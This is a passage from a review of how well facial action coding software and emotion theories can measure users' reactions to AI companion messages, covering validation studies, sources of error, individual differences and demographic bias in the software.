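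*Discrete Facial Encoding* (Tran, Siniukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing action units altogether. Its software builds a three-dimensional model of the face, separates expression from head angle and face shape, and learns its own set of facial movements. It predicted stress, depression and personality ratings better than automatically scored action units did. However, trained coders have no manual to check the learned movements against.

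### FaceReader against a trained coder

Companies usually validate their software on clear, deliberate expressions. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* (Hsu and Sato, 2023) cites F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76 for FaceReader 9 on two standard sets of posed faces.

In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) tested the same version in a more realistic setting. They used a camcorder to record 163 Dutch speakers, each sitting alone in a laboratory and describing times they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. FaceReader scored 25 movements in these clips, and Manokara, a certified coder, spent about 200 hours coding 264 of the clips by hand.

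Only ten of the 25 movements reached the required F1 of 0.65. They were AU1, AU2, AU6, AU7, AU12, AU17, parted lips, a dropped jaw, closed eyes and a head turn to the right. AU4, AU14, AU15, AU23 and AU24 fell short, even though the room had controlled lighting, a plain background and a high-definition camera.

The pass mark was easier to reach for common movements. A program that reported a movement in every clip would score 0.67 on anything present in half of them, and FaceReader found a right head turn in more than 90% of the clips for several emotions. Frowns and downturned mouths were probably rare in happy memories, which would have lowered their scores. Nobody coded the clips a second time, so some of the mismatches may be the coder's mistakes, as Manokara and colleagues acknowledge. The test gives researchers no grounds for relying on FaceReader's AU4 and AU15 scores, though it doesn't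 prove that the software cannot detect those movements.

### Software against muscle activity

Human coders and software rely on video, but facial EMG does not, so it can show how much movement a video misses and how late the software registers a movement.

Hsu and Sato placed electrodes on 50 young Japanese women who watched other women smile or frown, either live through a video link or in recordings. People tend to imitate such expressions slightly without meaning to. The researchers compared activity in the smiling muscle, the zygomaticus major, with AU12 scores from three programs.

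| Program | Correlation with the muscle | Share of variance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 9 | 0.51 | 25% | 167–333 ms |
| OpenFace 2.2 | 0.45 | 20% | 33–100 ms |
| Py-Feat 0.6 | 0.34 | 11% | 67–133 ms |

Squaring the correlations shows that even the best program captured only about a quarter of the variation in muscle activity. On single trials, the programs were little better than guessing. FaceReader's AU12 score changed in the same direction as the muscle signal 56% of the time. OpenFace gave AU12 a constant score of zero in 45% of trials, although it had found the face and its other scores looked normal. OpenFace's delay figure excludes those trials.

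The group averages were much better. The electrodes showed that people imitated live smiles more strongly than recorded ones, and all three programs found the same difference. FaceReader and OpenFace missed a weaker effect, the difference between responses to recorded smiles and recorded frowns.

Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring facial mimicry*, used a consumer webcam and Affdex, a commercial program. Their 33 participants watched faces that gradually became happy or angry. The smiling muscle responded after about 400 milliseconds, but Affdex registered AU12 only after about 1,200. The correlation between the muscle's activity and the AU12 score peaked at 0.54, which means they shared 29% of their variance. The average AU12 score peaked at only 6%, so the typical response would have fallen far short of a 50% threshold.

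Much of the 800-millisecond delay probably arose because muscles activate before the skin visibly moves. The delay matters when events are close together. If a companion sends a joke and then a plea for attention a second later, software could register a smile at the joke after the plea has appeared.

The angry faces activated the corrugator, the muscle that lowers the brow in a frown, but neither Affdex's AU4 score nor its anger score responded. Hsu and Sato's programs also detected AU4 no better than chance. Both were unfair tests of whether software can detect spontaneous frowns. Hsu and Sato's electrodes and tape covered part of the brow, and Westermann and colleagues painted over their electrodes in the video, frame by frame, because Affdex repeatedly misidentified them as parts of the face.

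In an earlier experiment that Westermann and colleagues cite, people made happy and angry faces on purpose, and Affdex's anger score closely followed corrugator activity. The program can evidently detect a strong, deliberate frown. The movement that matters most here is the small, spontaneous frown of someone reading a message, and it remains uncertain whether the program can detect that.

### A user at home

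At home, users sit in whatever light they have, turn away and put their hands to their faces. *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software* (Burgess, Culpin and colleagues, 2023) tested FaceReader on 65 home videos of parents feeding and playing with their babies. FaceReader found the parent's face only about a quarter as often as human coders did. Burgess and colleagues think poor lighting and hidden faces may explain this. When FaceReader did find a face, its scores predicted the coders' judgements well for positive expressions and surprise but poorly for negative expressions. The videos came from wearable cameras during active play, so someone sitting in front of a laptop should be much easier to film.

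Even in a laboratory, Westermann and colleagues had to exclude five of their original 38 participants because bad light or glasses led Affdex to misplace its facial landmarks, although some people with glasses gave usable data. Manokara and colleagues warn that software may also mistake shadows for muscle movements and report too many action units. If a user's only light is the screen, the software might report facial movements whenever the picture changes.

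Hands, hair and scarves hide parts of the face, as the electrodes did in Hsu and Sato's study. Each participant had an electrode for the smiling muscle on one cheek only, and FaceReader's F1 for detecting imitated smiles was 0.57 on that side and 0.63 on the other. Covering the brow reduced AU4 detection to chance. A user who rests their forehead on one hand could have the same effect, and a program without a code for "not visible" might report that the brow is still.

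Head angle may affect software's broad judgements of emotion less than expected. Hu and colleagues sorted photographs by how far the face was turned from the camera and tested how well three programs chose among eight emotion labels. OpenFace 3.0 was right about 60% of the time for faces within 15 degrees of straight ahead and 59% for those beyond 45 degrees, while the other two programs each lost about five percentage points. These figures do not cover action units, however, and a program may still recognise a grin from the side when it can no longer detect a slight movement of the brow.

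Looking down is probably a bigger problem for people who type. A laptop camera then records lowered eyelids and a foreshortened brow, while a phone held in the lap films the face from below. Users look down most when writing a reply, when they may be reacting to what they have read.

Frame rate limits how well software can time a movement. The student's half-smile took 0.2 seconds to reach its peak. That is five frames at 25 frames per second but only one at five frames per second, which is too few to show how the smile developed. The shortest microexpressions could appear in only one frame of ordinary video. Wu and colleagues left microexpressions out of their toolkit because researchers usually record them with special equipment such as high-speed cameras.

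Live analysis can lower the frame rate further. In Hu and colleagues' tests, OpenFace 3.0 took 38 milliseconds per frame and Py-Feat took 82, or about 26 and 12 frames per second. An older laptop would be slower. If the program skips frames when the computer is busy, the gaps between frames become uneven, and software that assumes even spacing will give the wrong start time for a movement. Saving the video with the exact time of each frame avoids this, but it requires storing footage of someone's private conversations.

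Video compression discards fine detail. OpenFace 2.0 and Py-Feat use patterns of edges in the image, so they are probably less accurate when compression blurs the wrinkles beside the eyes or the dimple that marks AU14. Larger movements, such as a dropped jaw, should be easier to detect in compressed video.

Speech creates a different problem, because the movements are real but may not express emotion. Talking parts the lips and drops the jaw, and words with an m, b or p press the lips together, much as AU24 does. Manokara and colleagues could not tell whether their participants' lips parted because of emotion or because they were telling stories. This matters little for text chats. If users talk to a companion aloud, researchers would have to exclude the mouth while the user is speaking, or compare its movements with those the same user makes when saying similar words in a neutral conversation.

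### Which errors average out

Some errors are random. A program may miss a smile in one frame because of a momentary blur and report a false one in the next. The effect of such errors shrinks as observations accumulate, which is how Hsu and Sato's programs could be barely better than chance on single trials and still find the right difference between live and recorded smiles. Suppose a person reacts in the same way to 100 similar messages, and the software gets the direction of the change right 56% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of its readings would then be correct about 90% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame will usually cause one in the next, so a long recording of a single reaction doesn't reduce error as well as recordings of many separate reactions.

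Other errors are systematic but the same in every condition. If a program always labels the crease between someone's brows as AU4, or registers smiles 200 milliseconds late, comparing that person's responses to two kinds of message removes most of the error. Comparing different people does not, and some errors are larger for certain groups than for others.

The most dangerous errors are those that correlate with the variable being studied. In Hsu and Sato's experiment, OpenFace's AU12 score tended to drift upward during a trial, even when participants were watching someone frown. As a result, OpenFace scored more smiling at live frowns than at recorded ones. The difference was statistically significant but did not appear in the muscle activity. More trials would only have made this false result look more certain.

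Something similar could easily happen with companion messages. A guilt-laden plea may lead users to write longer replies, and so to look down for longer. It may also make them cover their mouths or turn away from the screen, so the software loses the face just as they react. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many usable frames they recorded for each kind of message, and by hand-coding a sample of reactions to each kind without knowing which message the user had seen.

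Even then, the software would detect smiles (AU12) much better than frowns (AU4). In an experiment with both flattering messages and guilt-laden pleas, it might therefore detect changes in people's faces only after the flattery, even if the pleas made them frown.

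## What do action units reveal about what a person feels?

If the software made no mistakes, it would record that the student lowered his brow and later half-smiled as he read his companion's message. Psychologists have argued for half a century about whether such a record could also show what he felt, and their theories make different predictions about a person alone at a screen.

### Four theories and a solitary face

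Paul Ekman's basic emotion theory holds that a few emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, each evolved with its own facial pattern. The emotion triggers the pattern automatically, and people then hide or exaggerate it to suit social conventions, which Ekman calls display rules. People who are alone have nobody to hide their feelings from, so on this theory their faces should show those feelings most accurately. If the message made the student sad enough, he should have shown 1+4+15 or something close to it.

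Constructionists, the best known of whom is Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that "anger" refers to a varied set of episodes with no single facial pattern. An angry person may scowl, widen their eyes or laugh, depending on the situation, and a scowl may mean anger in one setting and concentration in another. Constructionists would therefore expect no particular pattern from the student, and would want to know what he was doing and thinking before interpreting his frown.

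Barrett and her colleagues tested the two views in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. The photographer Howard Schatz had written detailed scenarios for actors to portray, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Raters judged which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and coders scored the actors' faces in 604 photographs. The researchers counted a predicted expression as strongly reliable if it appeared in at least 70% of the scenarios for its emotion, and as moderately reliable if it appeared in at least 40%. No emotion reached 70%, and only fear, happiness and surprise reached 40%. But these were performances, and actors may avoid an obvious expression because it looks like bad acting.

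Basic emotion theorists claim that angry people scowl often enough for others to infer anger from a scowl. They have never claimed that everyone scowls whenever they are angry. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on both researchers' books, argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, but that they contradict each other much less than they think.

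Alan Fridlund disagrees more sharply with Ekman. His behavioural ecology view treats facial displays as tools for influencing other people. A smile makes friendly contact more likely, whatever the person smiling feels. In *Debate: Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell* (2015), he rejects the idea that faces "convey happiness", because he knows of no scientific method for confirming whether happiness is present. Carlos Crivelli helped extend this view in *Facial Displays are Tools for Social Influence* (2018). On this account, the student's facial displays depend on whom he is addressing, even if he only imagines that person.

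Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner developed the semantic space approach, which starts from data instead of a fixed list of emotions. They collect very large numbers of reactions and work out statistically how many kinds of feeling people report and how many of these show in the face. They find many more than six kinds, and the kinds blend into one another. The approach predicts that the face of a person at a screen will carry some information about many feelings, but that a single reaction will reveal little about any one of them.

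The theorists have moved closer together. Keltner comes from the basic emotion tradition, yet in the debate he and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. People can communicate gratitude by touch, for example, but apparently not through the face. Keltner and Cordaro also put the usual correlation between reported emotion and the predicted facial movements at only 0.25 to 0.40.

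### Smiling with nobody there

*Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (Fridlund, 1991) directly tested the idea of an imagined audience. In the study, 64 students watched a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. One group came and watched alone. The other students each came with a friend, who either sat beside them or went to another room, supposedly to take psychological tests or to watch the same tape. None of the students guessed that the friends in other rooms were doing neither. Electrodes recorded the smiling muscle, but Fridlund told the students that the electrodes were measuring brain waves.

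The students smiled more when the viewing was more social, but their reported happiness did not follow the same pattern. Those who believed a friend was watching the tape elsewhere smiled more than those who believed their friend was taking tests, though both groups watched alone. When Fridlund described the experiment to laypeople and experts on emotion, both predicted that smiling would follow feeling.

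Each group had only 16 students, and they rated their feelings once for the whole tape, which is a crude measure compared with a continuous recording of muscle activity. But an earlier experiment gave similar evidence. In *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) found that people smiled more when they imagined enjoying themselves with others than when they imagined doing so alone.

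Facial expression still depends partly on feeling. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995) varied the strength of the emotional material as well as the company, and concluded that both affect how intense an expression is. The effect of company also differs between emotions. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) review laboratory experiments in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* and report that company generally increases smiling at funny things and makes no difference to expressions of surprise. For sadness, some experiments found more expression in company, some less and some no change.

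Using a companion chatbot may always be a social situation, even when the user is physically alone. Fridlund counts talking to pets, dolls, houseplants and "errant golf balls" as implicitly social, and talking to a chatbot that answers by name is surely more social than talking to a golf ball. Users might therefore smile at a companion's greeting much as they would smile back at a friend. In a comparison of two chatbots, the one that seems more like a person could draw more smiles without making anyone happier.

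### How often the face follows the feeling

The most direct evidence on the theories comes from experiments that induce an emotion, ask people what they feel and record their faces. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined such studies in three meta-analyses covering Ekman's six emotions.

| Studies included | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
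| Those that scored full expressions with FACS | Co-occurrence of emotion and expression | 0.13 |
| Those that scored full or partial expressions, with FACS or another system | Co-occurrence of emotion and expression | 0.23 |
| Those that measured the intensity of both | Correlation between the two intensities | 0.30 |

If we read co-occurrence as a proportion, the full predicted face appeared in about one emotional episode in eight, and at least part of it appeared in fewer than one in four. The association was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

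Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that follow the same person across several events, and kept studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. Witkower and colleagues think the association would have been larger with these studies included.

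Much of the dispute is about what "reliably" means. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for psychology and good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, but the two share only 9% of their variance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of having a stronger feeling than average, compared with 50% by chance. Witkower and colleagues' reading suits an experimenter comparing hundreds of reactions to two kinds of message, while Durán and Fernández-Dols's suits someone who wants to know what the student felt.

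The objection about excluded studies is strong. Comparing different people mixes up how much they feel with how expressive they are, and Reisenzein and colleagues consider correlations within one person the most informative measure. The averages they collected vary widely with what people were reacting to.

| What people reacted to | Feeling they rated | Facial measure | Average correlation within a person |
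|---|---|---|---|
| Funny films | Amusement, moment by moment | Smiling | 0.68–0.73 |
| Jokes and cartoons | How funny they were | Smiling or smiling muscle | 0.56–0.71 |
| Pictures | Pleasantness | Smiling muscle | about 0.30 |
| Words | Pleasantness | Smiling muscle | about 0.10 |
| Pictures | Unpleasantness | Brow muscle | about 0.35 |
| Words | Unpleasantness | Brow muscle | about 0.10 |

Amusement is clearly the exception, so adding it back would raise the figure for happiness but wouldn't make faces more informative about guilt. The results for words are discouraging for using facial coding to test text-based companions. A personal message probably affects its reader more than a word in an experiment does, but it may not produce the reactions that a film does.

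Basic emotion theorists usually explain low figures by saying that the feeling was too weak or that people suppressed the expression. Reisenzein and colleagues find neither explanation convincing as a general account. Facial EMG detects movements too small to see, but studies that used it typically found lower correlations, perhaps because the electrodes also pick up other muscles. People who were alone did not usually show a close match between feeling and expression, except for amusement. The events were not always mild, either. In one experiment, people left the laboratory and unexpectedly found themselves in a strange new room. Each component of the surprise expression, such as raised brows, appeared in no more than a third of them.

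### A thousand faces and one face

The largest study of the question, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), gives a much more favourable figure, though only for averages. People in North America, Europe, Japan and elsewhere recorded themselves on their own webcams while watching short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes, producing 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos. After each video, most participants chose the emotions they had felt from a list of 34 and rated the strength of each.

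Raters who did not know which video was playing then watched the reactions in two-second pieces and picked the emotions they saw. A neural network also labeled the emotions. Cowen and colleagues used these scores to predict the average feelings that each video produced, always testing the model on a video it had not been fitted to. The participants' reports contained 21 distinguishable dimensions of feeling, and their faces predicted at least 12. The predictions merged some feelings, including fear with anxiety and, more surprisingly, sadness with anger.

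With one recording per video, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging the reactions of many viewers raised it to 0.70 and 0.80, respectively.

Averaging helps because people react so differently to the same thing. One viewer laughs at a practical joke, another winces for the victim and a third barely moves. Cowen and colleagues estimated that a single American recording captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. As recordings accumulate, the personal differences cancel out and the common reaction remains. For *N* recordings of each video, the share captured is:

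share = (*N* × 0.145) ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × 0.145)

Ten recordings capture 63% and a hundred capture 94%. Multiplying 0.70 by the square root of the share gives the expected correlation with reported feeling, which is about 0.27 for one recording, 0.56 for ten and 0.68 for a hundred. The correlation for one recording is almost exactly what Cowen and colleagues observed. The 0.70 is itself an estimate of the correlation a very large audience would yield.

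The single-recording figure measures how well one viewer's face predicts what the average viewer felt, not how well it reveals that viewer's own feelings. Someone who hated a video that everyone else loved, and looked as if they hated it, would count as an error. When Cowen and colleagues compared people's faces with what those people said they felt, about 70% of what the faces explained was specific to the individual. This is encouraging because it means that a face carries information about its owner that the video alone does not. But they could not say how accurate such individual readings are, because they did not know how consistently people rate their own feelings.

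There are also reasons to expect worse results with a chatbot. Participants saw on-screen instructions to "Use your face expressively" and to react so that others could understand their feelings. Cowen and colleagues added these instructions after people in pilot studies said they had held back. Many of the reactions may therefore have been deliberate communication, which fits Fridlund's view that facial expressions serve to communicate. The predictions also came from emotion labels, not action units. Software scored the action units only afterwards, to describe the 12 patterns, so the study does not show that a researcher with only FACS codes would do as well.

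An experimenter who filmed a hundred people reading the same guilt-laden plea might therefore learn something about how it usually makes people feel, but would learn far less about the student's feelings by the same method.

### The lowered brow

AU4 is one of the least specific facial movements, although it is the obvious one to look for after a hurtful message. Reisenzein and colleagues note that it is the most frequently observed part of the predicted expressions for sadness, anger and fear. In one set of experiments it was also the most common reaction to disgusting things, and some surprising events produce it as often as they produce raised brows. The researchers suggest that it accompanies something these states share, such as displeasure, a blocked goal or mental effort.

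A lowered brow can reflect mental effort, which is a problem here because reading takes effort. Fridlund recorded brow muscle activity in his smiling experiment partly to check whether some groups were concentrating harder than others. People also lower their brows against glare, such as from a bright screen in a dark bedroom.

Namba, Kabir and colleagues (2017), in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, minimized the influence of an audience by secretly filming Japanese students as they watched emotional films alone. They asked permission to use the recordings afterwards. AU4 appeared in 17 of the 116 reactions they coded, and none of the students' ratings of 16 feelings significantly predicted it. With so few frowns, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Higher ratings of surprise did predict AU1, and higher ratings of disgust predicted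 AU10 (upper lip raiser).

Even if people frown more when they are upset, most frowns may have another cause. Suppose a user lowers their brow at 40% of the messages that upset them and at 20% of the rest, and that one message in ten is upsetting. Out of 100 messages, they will frown at four of the ten upsetting ones and 18 of the other 90. Only four of the 22 frowns, or 18%, are at messages that upset them.

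Timing can help rule out some explanations. The student's brow began to move 0.8 seconds after the ten-word message appeared. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, he would have reached "I suppose you'll" by then. He may have taken in the whole line at a glance, or guessed what was coming from the first words. But he may also have frowned because he had started to read. His chin and lips moved at 1.4 seconds, also before he would have finished the sentence. Only the half-smile began after that point.

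### The smile

AU12 is a better guide to feeling than AU4, at least for amusement. Namba and colleagues filmed students without their knowledge, and those who smiled rated their amusement about two points higher, on a scale from 0 to 8, than those who did not. They also reported less pain and disgust.

Smiling is much less closely tied to other pleasant feelings than to amusement. The correlations for pleasant pictures and words are low, and Manokara and colleagues found that smiling was distinctively associated with only eight of the 22 positive emotions they studied, while five had no specific facial action. This weakens the case for using smiles to detect flattery, because being told that one is wise and sensitive may be very pleasant without being funny.

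People also smile when they are not enjoying themselves. Miletić and colleagues saw this in students struggling with manipulative websites, and Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) had earlier seen it in an experiment on frustration. When they asked people to act frustrated, about 90% did not smile, but when they actually frustrated people, about 90% did, even though they reported considerable frustration. A researcher who relied on how frustration is supposed to look would have misread most of these faces.

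Human judges did worse than chance at recognising the frustrated smiles, but software that tracked how each smile developed over time could tell them from delighted smiles 92% of the time. The timing of a smile evidently reveals more than its presence alone. But the software only had to choose between two kinds of smile, both from situations the researchers had set up. A companion user's smile could also be polite, affectionate, embarrassed or wry.

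The student's half-smile could fit several of these. He might have found the companion's self-pity funny, felt caught out by it, or smiled as he would at a friend fishing for reassurance. If he was amused, he may have seen through the plea, which would be almost the opposite of being manipulated by it.

### Curiosity and guilt

A company could keep people in a conversation by making them curious about what comes next or guilty about leaving. Neither feeling is among Ekman's six basic emotions, so the usual tables that match emotions to action units leave both out.

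Researchers have studied interest more than curiosity. The two are close but perhaps not identical, and Fridlund's rating form listed them separately. Manokara and colleagues found that people showing interest turned their heads but did not move their facial muscles. They suggest that people break eye contact to think. The head turn appeared in 96% of the clips about interest, but it was only 6% more likely there than in the clips overall, so it was hardly distinctive. In Cowen and colleagues' study, interest was one of the 12 dimensions that could be predicted from faces, and Japanese participants in particular expressed it with raised brows, raised upper eyelids and pursed lips. The study of actors included 63 scenarios that evoked interest, but the predicted expression did not reach even moderate reliability. These results do not establish an agreed pattern for interest, let alone for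 curiosity.

There is even less evidence about guilt. In the 2015 debate, Keltner and Cordaro list it among ten negative emotions that researchers are studying, but the large studies of faces mostly leave it out. Cowen and colleagues' raters could choose shame or embarrassment but not guilt, and guilt is not one of the 21 dimensions of feeling. Namba and colleagues did not ask about it. The actors' scenarios covered shame and embarrassment, and neither produced a reliable facial expression.

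Embarrassment has a recognisable display, according to Keltner and Cordaro, but it involves more than facial muscles. The person suppresses a smile, lowers their head and looks away. If guilt looked similar, a coder who recorded only facial action units would miss the head and gaze movements, while a coder who recorded those too could mistake a user looking down to type for someone showing part of the display.

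Observers may still feel sure that they can see guilt, especially if they have read the conversation. Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, studied how people combine a face with a description of the situation. They compared people's judgements with a formula for the probability of an emotion *e*, given a situation *s* and a face *f*:

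P(*e* | *s*, *f*) ∝ P(*e* | *s*) × P(*e* | *f*) ÷ P(*e*)

Knowledge of the situation alone accounted for people's judgements as well as the full formula did, and sometimes better. The face alone did not.

The formula shows how this could mislead someone who is judging reactions to a companion. Suppose an observer thinks that users feel guilty 10% of the time, that a frown like the student's raises this to 15%, and that a guilt-laden plea raises it to 50%. An observer who sees both the plea and the frown should put the chance of guilt at about 61%. Most of that confidence comes from the observer's beliefs about pleas, so the judgement can't serve as independent evidence of what the plea did. Coders who haven't seen the message avoid this circularity, but in this example they could put the chance of guilt at only 15%, so a researcher who wanted to find out whether the student felt guilty would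 have to ask him.

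## How much do people differ, and can a personal baseline correct for it?

A coder rated the student's lowered brow as C, or marked. That is an ordinary reaction if he frowns at every email, but a strong one if his face hardly ever moves. Software also reads some faces more accurately than others. When Hinduja and colleagues regrouped the people in their test, their network's F1 score for AU4 varied between 0.26 and 0.43. Two other networks were unstable on the same action units, so the variation came mostly from the people rather than the software's design. Anyone comparing two users therefore has to separate differences in how their faces move from differences in how well the software reads them.

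### Expressiveness as a trait

*Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* provides the best evidence that people differ consistently. In one study, 52 people each had a video call with a researcher who posed as another participant. They chatted with her, haggled over a bonus after she proposed keeping 80% of it, and then tried to make her like them. Software scored how much their faces moved and how varied the movements were. People who were expressive in the opening chat also tended to be expressive while haggling (correlation 0.61) and while trying to be liked (0.82).

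The other study used unscripted video conversations between 1,315 Americans, many of whom had talked to several partners.

| Comparison | Amount of movement | Variety of movement |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation against the same person's others (640 people) | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| First against last conversation, at least four months apart (115 people) | 0.55 | 0.36 |

People differed a lot. The software detected the combination for happiness about 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so some people must have smiled through most of the call and others very little.

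Part of this stability may come from the software, which could mistake a permanent facial crease for a movement in every call. Strangers who watched clips from the first study thought they could read expressive people better, but were no more accurate about what those people had felt or intended. An experimenter who recruited only expressive people would record more movement but might not learn more about feelings.

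Some of the variation is anatomical, since people differ even in which facial muscles they have.

### Age and culture

Older and younger adults do not differ consistently in how much they express emotion, according to *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (Sato and Saito, 2024). Many studies report no difference, and the others disagree about the direction. However, the link between feeling and expression may weaken with age. In one experiment with emotional films, older adults' brow activity followed their unpleasant feelings less closely than young adults' did. Only three studies have compared this link across ages. One found no difference, but it asked people how activated they felt, not how unpleasant the feeling was. If the link does weaken, a frown is poorer evidence of distress in an older adult than in a younger one.

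Display rules differ between cultures, which might partly explain why Cowen and colleagues' figure for single recordings was much lower in Japan than in the United States, though viewers may also have felt differently about the videos. Culture can even reverse the effect of an illness. *Facial expression to emotional stimuli in non-psychotic disorders* (Davies, Wolz and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a sad film in which depressed European Americans were less likely to cry than their non-depressed peers, while depressed Americans of East Asian descent reacted more strongly than non-depressed people of the same descent. A correction for depression developed in one group could therefore make scores less accurate in another.

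### Depression, autism and loneliness

Lonely or distressed people may rely on AI companions most, and their faces are often the hardest to interpret. Davies and colleagues reviewed 39 articles that compared people with and without a psychiatric or developmental condition. The effect sizes below are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. At *d* = 0.5, the average person with a condition is less expressive than about 69% of the comparison group.

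| Condition | Positive expressions | Negative expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Fewer in four of seven studies (0.8–3.6), more in one | No significant difference in six of seven studies |
| Autism | Fewer in two of four studies (1.15–1.34) | Fewer in two of three studies, on one of two measures each (0.5–0.78) |
| Anorexia | Fewer (1.01) | Fewer (0.58) |
| Borderline personality disorder, while others excluded the person | Fewer (0.9) | More (0.7) |

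The studies were mostly small, which helps explain the wide ranges. For depression, an earlier meta-analysis that Davies and colleagues cite gives more moderate figures of 0.53 for reduced reactions to positive material and 0.25 for reduced reactions to negative material. Those figures cover emotional reactions in general, not just facial expressions.

People who showed less expression did not usually feel less. Of the 21 studies that also asked participants what they felt, 12 found no group difference in positive feelings and 11 found none in negative feelings. None of the five studies that asked people to make or copy expressions found a difference, so the muscles worked normally too. A depressed user might therefore enjoy a companion's flattery as much as anyone else but smile less.

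People with borderline personality disorder showed more negative expression than others when someone left them out, but less in two other experiments, with emotional pictures and films. This matters for companions that play on a fear of abandonment, because a threshold based on these patients' reactions to films could be wrong for a message that threatens to end the relationship.

Facial activity also varies among people with depression. *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony* compared patients with melancholic depression, a severe form marked by loss of pleasure, with other depressed patients as they watched a stand-up comedian. The melancholic patients showed less activity in six action units involved in smiling, including AU6 and AU12. In *Facial Expressions Track Depressive Symptoms in Old Age*, older adults with more depressive symptoms showed less AU12 and more 1+4 during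 emotional videos. The student's brow also moved in the 1+4 pattern after the plea, but a depressed user might show it after many messages that have nothing to do with guilt.

There is less evidence about loneliness. *The association of negative mood with automatic and effortful facial expression mimicry* recorded facial muscle activity while people looked at photographs of expressive faces or deliberately copied them. Lonelier people showed more activity in the smiling muscle when the face was sad. If they react to sad messages the same way, a lonely user might smile slightly at a plea without finding it funny. The evidence is mixed on whether lonely people smile back less at happy faces.

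### Parkinson's disease and botulinum toxin

Parkinson's disease often reduces spontaneous facial movement, so a patient can look indifferent while feeling a great deal. The reduced movement may also make it harder for patients to recognise other people's emotions. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* reports that less expressive patients tend to be worse at this. In healthy people, the correlation between imitating frowns and recognising anger was 0.32. Patients may therefore react less to a companion's animated avatar partly because they miss what its face is meant to convey.

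Botulinum toxin (Botox) weakens the muscles it is injected into, usually for a few months. Cosmetic injections often target the muscles that produce AU4. A treated user could be angry or upset but show little or no AU4. The loss depends on the dose and the time since the injection, so researchers can't apply one correction to all treated users.

### When software reads some faces less well

A measure has measurement invariance if the same thing gets the same score in every group. For action units, two people who lower their brows equally should on average get the same AU4 score, whatever their age or skin tone:

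average score for a given movement in group A = average score for that movement in group B

If this fails, a difference between groups could come from the software even when everyone's face moves in the same way.

*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) tested the idea on photographs of posed emotions from two Western and two Taiwanese collections, using only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. FaceReader named the emotion correctly in 99.6% of the Western pictures and 89% of the Taiwanese ones, even with its model for East Asian faces. DeepFace, a free program, scored 87.1% and 76.5%.

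The gap was widest for negative emotions.

| Expression | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Angry | 98% | 65% | 86% | 62% |
| Sad | 100% | 59% | 79% | 48% |

Li and colleagues conclude that happiness scores are invariant enough for comparing cultures. That seems fair for FaceReader, but DeepFace lost 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues think the programs learned mostly from young Western faces. The Taiwanese models may also have posed sadness and anger differently, though human raters had no trouble with the pictures. The test covered emotion labels, not action units, so it shows that invariance can fail but not how large the error would be for AU4.

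Age also mattered. FaceReader was right about 92% of the young faces in the Taiwanese pictures and 77% of the older ones, though only 88 pictures showed older people. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which compared several newer expression-recognition models, found the largest disparities by race and generally the smallest by age. The size of the age gap seems to depend on the program and the pictures.

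Sometimes the software finds no face at all. For *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create 10,710 pictures of faces, half of them neutral, and ran FaceReader on them. It failed to detect 11.4% of Black faces and 1.0% of white faces, and 6.8% of old faces and 1.2% of young ones. The failures were concentrated in pictures of pain. For Black faces, the rate rose from 3.7% when the face was neutral to 29.9% when it showed pain. An experiment with this problem would lose more data when people reacted most strongly, and more from some groups than others. The generator may have drawn some groups' pain less realistically, so the rates for real faces could differ.

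*Remote Data Collection During a Pandemic* found no significant difference by race in OpenFace's confidence in locating children's facial features. But average confidence was 77% for 11 African American children and 87% for 57 white children, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

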